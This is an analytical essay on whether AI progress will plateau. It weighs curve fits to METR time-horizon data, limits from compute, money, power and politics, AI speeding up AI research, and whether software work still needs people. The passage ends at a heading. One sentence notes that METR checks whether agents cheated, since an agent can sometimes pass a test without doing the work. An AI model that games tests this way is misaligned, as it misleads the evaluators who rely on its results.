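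Measurement error makes it even harder to tell a logistic curve from an exponential. When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 9% below the exponential. At the inflection point it is 50% below, but that gap is no larger than the uncertainty about a single model. METR's range for GPT-5 on the original tasks ran from 68 to 281 minutes, about a factor of two in each direction. Measuring several models helps, but less than it might seem, because any peculiarity of the tasks they share affects them all.

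### Multiplying base ability by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also built a second model to explain why progress might look exponential and still be about to end. It treats ability as a product:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the model's base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and r is the quality of its reasoning, set to zero for models without reasoning training. Both b and r follow separate logistic curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their weights. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the gains from pretraining were fading just as reasoning models arrived and kept the overall trend going.

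They support the idea with a theorem about k technologies whose effects multiply. Each follows the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and the inflection points are evenly spaced at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

While all k technologies are young, each grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, so their product grows roughly as e^(kx), where x is time. Each time one of them levels off, the product's growth per unit of time falls by a factor of e. With three technologies, the product first grows about 20-fold per unit of time, then sevenfold, then less than threefold, and then it stops growing. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most a fourfold improvement remains.

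In the theorem, growth can only slow down, because every technology is present from the start. In METR's data, growth has sped up. The doubling time on its original tasks was 196 days over the whole period but only 109 days for models released since 2024. The fitted model can produce this acceleration because reasoning switches on partway through. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how progress might end than for explaining progress so far.

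### How well the curves fit

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, which is lower when a curve passes closer to METR's measurements. The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fitting tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Time horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
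| Base × reasoning, both logistic | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of time horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, flexible curves | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but the comparison favours it. It has three adjustable numbers where METR's exponential has two, and it is the only curve that was fitted by minimising the error reported in the table. Because that error is measured in squared minutes, it also depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error adds about 300 to the total for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a time horizon of 173 minutes, but only 0.3 for the original GPT-4, which has a time horizon of 5.4 minutes.

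The last row shows how much the choice of target matters. When γ₂ is close to zero, the product of two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's. If Ge and colleagues had fitted this product to time horizons in minutes, its error could not have been larger than that of METR's curve, yet it is more than eight times larger. The table is therefore poor evidence that growth is logistic.

All these errors are also in-sample, because Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. They acknowledge this and warn that the comparison between different kinds of fit is unfair. They say their aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they still regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

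Their second model makes a prediction that later data can test. It stays close to METR's original trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that trend's seven-month doubling gives a time horizon of about six hours in early June 2026. By then both base ability and reasoning have reached at least half their ceilings, so the overall ceiling is at most 24 hours. It is probably closer to 12, because base ability has had 18 months to level off. If the best models were near 16 hours in May, both the model's prediction and METR's seven-month trend were too low even before the expected plateau. The change of tasks could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

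### If progress depends on breakthroughs

Ge and colleagues' central argument does not depend on any of these dates. If progress has come from successive breakthroughs, and the gains from each eventually level off, then progress will stop when the breakthroughs stop. A smooth past trend is only weak evidence against this, because it may consist of separate advances that happened to follow one another closely. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. Their account includes only two big advances, pretraining at scale and reasoning, which is too few to estimate how often such advances happen.

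Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger view held by some sceptics, that current AI systems lack the kind of creativity needed to invent the methods that would replace them. If so, the next breakthrough would have to come from people, though more people are looking for one than ever before.

But progress may depend less on breakthroughs than this argument assumes. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the steady gains from better algorithms to many small improvements. These tend to get harder to find. By one estimate they cite, maintaining the historical growth in chip performance takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Yet chips kept improving because the industry hired those researchers, and AI companies may be able to use AI for some of the extra work. Without another breakthrough, progress would probably slow as reasoning matures, but it would nearly stop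 for years only if the small improvements ran out too.

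## The argument that money, chips, power or politics will stop progress

AI research depends on experiments that need compute, so even small improvements could stop if companies could no longer afford or obtain more of it. People who expect a plateau for this reason can accept that scaling works. They argue that companies have been increasing the inputs to AI much faster than the world can sustain.

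According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, and this spending is growing about fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to about $2.5 trillion, roughly 8% of the current US economy.

### When each input could run short

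The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly fivefold growth a year.

| Input | Recent growth per year | When it might start to slow training |
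|---|---|---|
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | About 2027 |
| New AI chips, by computing power | 2.5-fold | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Capital spending by large cloud companies | 1.7-fold | 2028, on several banks' forecasts |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | No clear date, but after 2030 if current trends hold |

Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a company that spends too long training one model could do better by starting later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the useful maximum at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

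The supply of chips is a tighter limit. Frontier training compute has been growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips, which is possible only while the leading developers use a modest share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. To keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

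Customers also compete with research for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the amount of text the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold.

Spending forecasts point to a slowdown at about the same time. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' capital spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. Analysts then expect between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If they are right, chips keep improving at the same rate, and the companies spend the same share on chips and keep the old ones running, the companies' total computing power would multiply by about 2.3 in 2027 but only by about 1.7 in 2029.

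Several forecasters expect AI spending to slow or fall in 2028, according to *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026). JPMorgan thinks it will nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then almost stop growing by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow by 12% in 2028, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Their consensus for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Forecasts for 2027 also differ. Goldman Sachs expects the largest AI companies to spend $1.2 trillion, while the research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

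A stronger reason to expect a slowdown is that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are running out of their own cash. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year, but their cash from operations has grown only 23%. On that trend, spending would exceed cash from operations in about the third quarter of 2026, and any further growth in spending would depend on borrowing or selling shares.

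So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and lent about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, a supplier, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. Investors provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection, but at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for a company whose revenue grew fivefold in the following months, but these deals do not show how lenders would treat a company whose revenue disappointed them.

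Electricity has been the hardest limit so far. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2031, at a cost of $7 trillion. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, but only where they can get a grid connection and permits. Power therefore affects where and how quickly companies build, but there is little evidence that it will stop them before 2030.

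### How slower compute growth would slow AI

These limits would slow the growth of compute without reducing the total. Their effect on progress depends on how much progress relies on that growth, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates with a simple model.

First, the time horizon h depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

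h = F(A · C)

If A doubles, a company gets the same result from half the compute. F can at first be any smooth function.

Second, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is how quickly A rises over time. The number β says how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ says how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

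growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithms eventually settles at λ/β times that of compute, the rate at which A^β and E^λ grow equally fast. If algorithms improve faster than this, A^β outgrows E^λ and the improvement slows, while if they improve more slowly, it speeds up.

Third, compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In this model that is possible only if F is a power law, which means that a 1% increase in A · C always raises the time horizon by the same percentage, s. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute, then

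growth of h = s · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45, so ten times more training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which implies that nearly half of the effect of extra compute comes through better algorithms.

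The model assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits research, so it rules out AI researchers making up for scarce compute. Adding human researchers changes the result little. If staff grew at OpenAI's recent rate, halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models that use the same algorithms but differ in size should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two open-weight model families that come in several sizes.

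With different starting levels allowed for each family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

The result only weakly supports the model. It rests on two families of AI models, and most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were tested on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than usual. The paper does not present the evidence as decisive, partly because some of the levelling off remained after the correction.

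### From a day's work to a month's

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the longest time horizon of a public model was 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 2.6 more doublings.

| Growth of compute | Doubling time | Time from 27 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As now, about 5-fold a year | 3.6 months | 9.5 months |
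| Half the rate, about 2.2-fold a year | 7.2 months | 19 months |
| A quarter of the rate, about 1.5-fold a year | 14.4 months | 38 months |

The second row is a little worse than if frontier compute grew only as fast as the supply of new chips. The third is close to what would happen if companies stopped increasing their spending, because better chips alone would give them about 1.5 times as much compute each year. In that case, month-long tasks would arrive around the start of 2030 instead of in autumn 2027. That is a long delay for a company planning its hiring, but it is not a plateau, because time horizons would still grow by almost 80% a year.

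Whitfill and colleagues based a projection on OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, models reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models start further from the goal and cover more of the distance after compute growth slows. The delays grow if returns to compute diminish, and there are hints of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would then come seven years late instead of two.

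These dates are already outdated, because the projection starts from a doubling time of seven months. At the current pace, models would reach one-month tasks in 2027, before the growth of OpenAI's compute was expected to slow.

The faster pace also conflicts with the model. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, their growth rate can double only if compute's growth rate doubles, and Epoch AI's figures show nothing close to that. METR's change of tasks may explain part of the difference. Otherwise, something besides the amount of compute, such as reasoning training, must be driving much of the recent progress. A compute slowdown would then slow progress less than the model predicts, at least until that other source weakened.

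### If compute stopped growing

The proportional rule seems to imply that progress would end as soon as compute stopped growing. But that rule describes only the long run. With a fixed amount of compute, researchers could still run new experiments every day, and the equation for algorithms shows what would follow. Its solution for constant E is

A = A₀ · (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the quality of algorithms when compute stops growing, g is their growth rate at that moment, and t is the number of years since. Training compute is constant too, so the time horizon becomes

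h = h₀ · (1 + βgt)^(s/β)

This curve has no ceiling. It rises ever more slowly, and each doubling takes 2^(β/s) times as long as the one before.

How slow that is depends on numbers nobody knows well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but they give no separate value for β, so the table uses two possible values. It also uses two values of s, the paper's 0.45 and the 0.8 that would be needed to explain a 3.6-month doubling time with compute growing fivefold a year.

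| s | β | From 27 to 54 hours | From 54 to 108 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.45 | 1 | 2.8 years | 13 years |

In the first row, AI would still improve quickly for several years, but in the last row, progress after the first doubling would be so slow that most employers would call it a plateau. So constant compute could produce something close to the plateau scenario, but only if ideas get harder to find fairly quickly.

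Freezing budgets would also not hold compute constant, because chips would keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. Stopping the growth of compute would probably require a sudden shock.

### A financial shock

On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one area was more and more likely to spread to another. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion,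 and says these debts and commitments could come under strain if investors came to expect less revenue from AI.

Anthropic's borrowing is an example of circular financing. Broadcom and Google profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips, and they also guarantee part of the debt that pays for the chips and data centres, which makes it easier to raise the money. If Anthropic stopped paying, the losses would spread to both companies, which could lose business and owe money to lenders at the same time.

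Weaker companies are already under pressure. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, lost at least half of their market value between 6 October and 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

A crash would take time to affect AI models. JPMorgan points out that much of the money that companies raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028, so a crash in 2027 would mainly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and later. If spending on chips then fell by half and stayed there, improvements in chips would bring annual purchases of computing power back to their old level in a little under two years. After an 80% fall, the recovery would take four years, and longer if chipmakers cut their research. Companies would keep the chips they already had, and their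 total compute would still grow, though slowly.

A financial crash could cause a long slowdown, but probably not a plateau by itself. A plateau would be more likely if the crash followed a disappointing generation of models, because lenders would have less reason to return and researchers would have fewer promising ideas to test.

### Moratoriums, war and an agreed pause

Local opposition to data centres became a national political force in the United States in 2026. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large new data centres, which stops projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The moratorium lasts one year (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

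The November elections brought more opponents of data centers to power. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that 35% of the 34 newly elected governors support bans or moratoriums. One of them, Gina Hinojosa of Texas, promised an "immediate moratorium" until the state legislature passes protections for residents. About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to be built in Texas, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

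The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% on 5 November as investors reacted to the results, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. But if new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, losing 30% of one year's additions would delay the buildout by less than five months. Companies can also move projects to other states or countries. To stop progress, moratoriums would have to spread widely and last much longer than New York's.

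A war over Taiwan could do far more damage, because factories there make most of the world's most advanced AI chips. A blockade could cut off the supply within weeks, and replacement factories would take years to build and equip. Developers would still have their existing chips, so the result would be close to the constant-compute case, or somewhat worse as chips wore out. Of the supply shocks, this one could most plausibly hold compute flat for five years.

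Governments could also stop progress deliberately by agreeing to a pause. Unlike every other limit, a pause could prohibit companies from training more capable models even when they had the money and chips. It could last as long as the participants wanted, but both the United States and China would probably have to take part.

If China stayed out of an agreement to stop AI development, it would not quickly overtake American developers. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's main AI data centres has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. But American companies would still be reluctant to stop while a rival continued.

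Governments would also need a way to check that everyone was complying. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI already uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. But a limit on the size of training runs would become harder to enforce over time. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with about a fortieth of the compute, in a data centre that inspectors might easily miss. A pause of many years would therefore also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

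## The argument that progress continues until coding is automated

People who expect no plateau can accept that money, chips or power will eventually run short. They argue that AI will learn to build software without people before then, because its abilities are growing very fast and it now does part of the research that improves AI. Most of their evidence comes from METR's time horizons and AI companies' records of the work agents do for their researchers.

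### From one hour to 27 hours

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the longer set introduced in January as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models failed few of its tasks. For its November update, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America.

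Long tasks are difficult to design. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand copies of a model could solve them at once. METR looks for work that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. The professionals it pays for comparison have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR also checks whether agents cheated, since an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work.

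The 27-hour time horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported apply to tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon. At that time, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and the doubling time was seven months. At that pace, the best models would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026 and 27 hours by the end of 2027.

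METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is imprecise, but the speed has held up well under checks by outsiders. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, time horizons grow that much in a little over four months, so the error would have only a small effect on a forecast's dates.

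A tenfold increase is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Models could therefore cross that range quickly, which makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look more impressive than it was. This can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed that range by then.

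The data also show no sign yet of one slowdown that forecasters expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (RL) used a sizeable share of companies' compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The slowdown could still come in 2027, but companies evidently still had room to scale up RL in November.

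### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, covers real tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

These numbers allow a rough comparison with METR's. If a typical task in this group takes a person 2.8 hours, and success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, the time horizon on OpenAI's real work was about 40 minutes in March and two hours and 20 minutes in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the increase since March implies a doubling time of just under four months, close to METR's. If success falls more steeply with length, the doubling time could be nearer five months. Researchers may also have learned which jobs to hand over, and that would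 raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and reached a much less optimistic conclusion. Naam compared the companies' records with METR time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's 80% time horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is too short to establish a trend, but the size of the gap between the extrapolated and internal time horizons is strong evidence that METR's figures greatly overstate how much work a company can delegate to agents without checking on it.

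Agents are also much better at some parts of the job than others. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves a finished model to its users.

Suppose an engineer spends 100 hours on monitoring and 100 on serving code, and agents take over the share of each that they can complete. The engineer keeps 21 hours of monitoring and 75 hours of serving code. The total falls by about half, and serving code goes from half of the job to 78% of it. In practice the saving would be smaller, because somebody has to find out which attempts failed. For serving code, where agents succeed 25% of the time, that checking could easily take longer than the agents save.

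OpenAI's September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), predicts the same shift, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

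OpenAI is nevertheless relying more and more on agents. The median researcher's agent use was worth over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August, and the November post gives a figure of $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day. So far, then, agents have changed people's work at OpenAI more than they have replaced people.

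### Whether AI's weaker skills are catching up

If agents stay bad at serving code, planning and judgment while they improve at everything else, companies will still need engineers for them. There is some evidence of this uneven progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design a useful evaluation.

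Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. Companies can still train models on such work, though it takes longer, and some of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over to it. METR's findings partly support him. METR earlier found exponential trends in other fields similar to the one in software, though at very different levels, and Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

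A two-year lag would be a serious delay for anyone expecting automation in 2027, but it would not be a plateau. It is harder to say whether that lag applies to the judgment that software development needs. When METR's staff judge none of the models' evaluation designs useful, the score is zero, and a single zero does not show how fast models are improving.

Progress in mathematics has persuaded some former doubters. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back for years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

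The comparison with mathematics works well for some AI research. A faster training script is as easy to recognise as a correct proof, and an agent can try hundreds of versions. The comparison works less well for a new training method, which may succeed on a small model and fail on a large one. Checking a proof takes very little compute, but testing an idea on a frontier model may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

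### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, better models produce better algorithms, which produce still better models. Progress might then continue even after compute growth slows. This feedback argument is the most important reply to the claim that limits on money, chips and power will stall progress.

There are signs that the feedback has started. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

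METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this finding, which is the most important one here. Anthropic's compute was also growing rapidly throughout, so the assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up research when compute is plentiful, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it were not.

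A small change to the compute-slowdown model shows what the feedback argument requires. Adding research labour L, whether human or AI, to the model's equation for algorithms gives

growth of A ∝ (L^α · E^(1−α))^λ / A^β

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute. As before, A is the quality of algorithms, E is experimental compute, λ says how much extra research input helps, and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find.

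Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling A lets those chips do twice as much AI work, L rises in proportion to A. With E constant, the formula becomes

growth of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

If αλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates even without more compute. If αλ is smaller than β, progress slows, but less than it would without AI researchers.

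Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. Since α cannot exceed 1, αλ would always be smaller than β, and progress on fixed compute would slow. The slowdown could still be much milder. With labour and compute weighted equally, and s = 0.8 and β = 1 as in one of the earlier examples, the step from 54 to 108 hours would take about 1.4 years instead of 2.6.

The estimate comes from a model that does not include AI researchers, so it is not conclusive. Better algorithms may make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run. L would then rise faster than A, and acceleration would be easier to reach.

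### The reply that experiments need compute

That formula generously assumes that enough extra labour can always compensate for a shortage of compute. Ege Erdil, a researcher and co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, doubts this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil was among those who expected a longer wait, with full automation only around 2040.

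Erdil had made much of this argument on Patel's podcast in 2025. The compute for experiments has grown along with the number of researchers, so the historical record can't show that researchers would have made the same discoveries without the added compute. Erdil also expects some human abilities to be much harder to automate than mathematics or coding, so success in those fields is weaker evidence than it seems that the rest of a job can be automated.

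How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute. A more general formula for research input is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a higher ρ means easier replacement. When ρ approaches zero, this becomes the previous formula with equal weights. The table shows how much research input would rise if compute stayed the same and only labour increased.

| How easily labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
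|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |
| Moderately (ρ near 0) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

In the last row, a company that acquired a million excellent AI researchers overnight would only double its research input, because the researchers would lack the capacity to test their many ideas.

Nobody has measured ρ well for AI researchers. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per researcher were at a record high, but its compute had grown too, and it expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. But labour can save compute, as it did when people sped up the fine-tuning script in METR's pilot. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an expensive run or choose experiments better, though they have yet to show that they can choose well.

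If compute growth slows towards the end of the decade, it should be possible to test which side is right. Under the feedback argument, time horizons would still double every few months. If Erdil is right, halving the growth of compute would roughly double the doubling time, however many AI researchers a company ran. That would delay the automation of coding by years in some cases, but even under the compute-bottleneck argument, progress would plateau only if compute almost stopped growing.

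### How the AI Futures Model reaches an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project combines these ideas in a quantitative forecast, the AI Futures Model. In simplified form, it gets from measured ability to an Automated Coder in four steps:

1. It projects how much compute and how many human researchers a leading AI company will have.
2. It estimates how quickly algorithms improve, given the compute for experiments and the coding work of people and AI. Better AI does more of the coding, so some feedback begins long before full automation.
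3. It multiplies training compute by the quality of algorithms to get "effective compute", and converts this into a time horizon using METR's past results.
4. It counts the Automated Coder as achieved once the time horizon passes a threshold that the forecasters choose.

The third step requires a judgment about whether doublings get easier. They might, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project. They might also get harder, for example because companies have fewer long projects to train models on.

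A simpler calculation shows how this judgment interacts with the threshold. It starts from 27 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, treats a working year as 2,000 hours, and leaves out the model's feedback.

| Time horizon required | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Every doubling 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% slower than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
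| 10 working years | 23 months | 34 months | 53 months |
| 100 working years | 27 months | 46 months | 87 months |

A threshold 100 times higher adds only ten months if doublings get quicker, but almost five years if they get slower. In that time, a shortage of compute or money could interrupt progress.

The threshold is probably the most important assumption, because it is the hardest to correct with data. Forecasters can update the doubling time whenever METR tests new models, but nobody will know the right threshold until a company would choose AI over its engineers. The threshold also has to account for everything METR's tasks leave out, including unclear requests, knowledge of a company's old code and cooperation with other people.

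Naam's comparison suggests how large that correction could be. If real work is as hard for agents as METR tasks 33 times as long, the threshold has to rise by about five doublings, which would take about 18 months at the current pace. If the gap keeps widening, as it did at OpenAI between June and October, a company might still need its engineers even when agents have a time horizon of many years on METR's tasks.

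## The argument that software needs people however good the models are

People who expect AI to keep improving, with no plateau, can still expect companies to employ developers if they think the remaining work needs people for reasons other than skill.

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make this case in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A team decides what to build, executes the plan by designing and writing the program, and delivers it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for its failures. All of this requires people who understand the code, the business and its customers. AI has already reduced the work of execution, so they think even instant, perfect execution would change little from here.

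They argue that deciding what to build is hard to automate because it means weighing users' needs, the market, a company's priorities and sometimes the law. AI will take over some of these decisions, but competitors can then get the same decisions from AI, so a company that wants an advantage has to compete on harder ones that people still make. People are also needed in delivery, because today's AI is too unreliable for a team to ship critical code that nobody has examined. Even if AI became reliable, societies could still use laws and shared norms to keep a person responsible.

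Only the legal argument is fully independent of how good the models are. Unreliability is a limit on ability, and the argument about competition also depends on ability, because companies will look to people for an advantage over their rivals only while people make some decisions better than AI does.

### Brooks's "No Silver Bullet"

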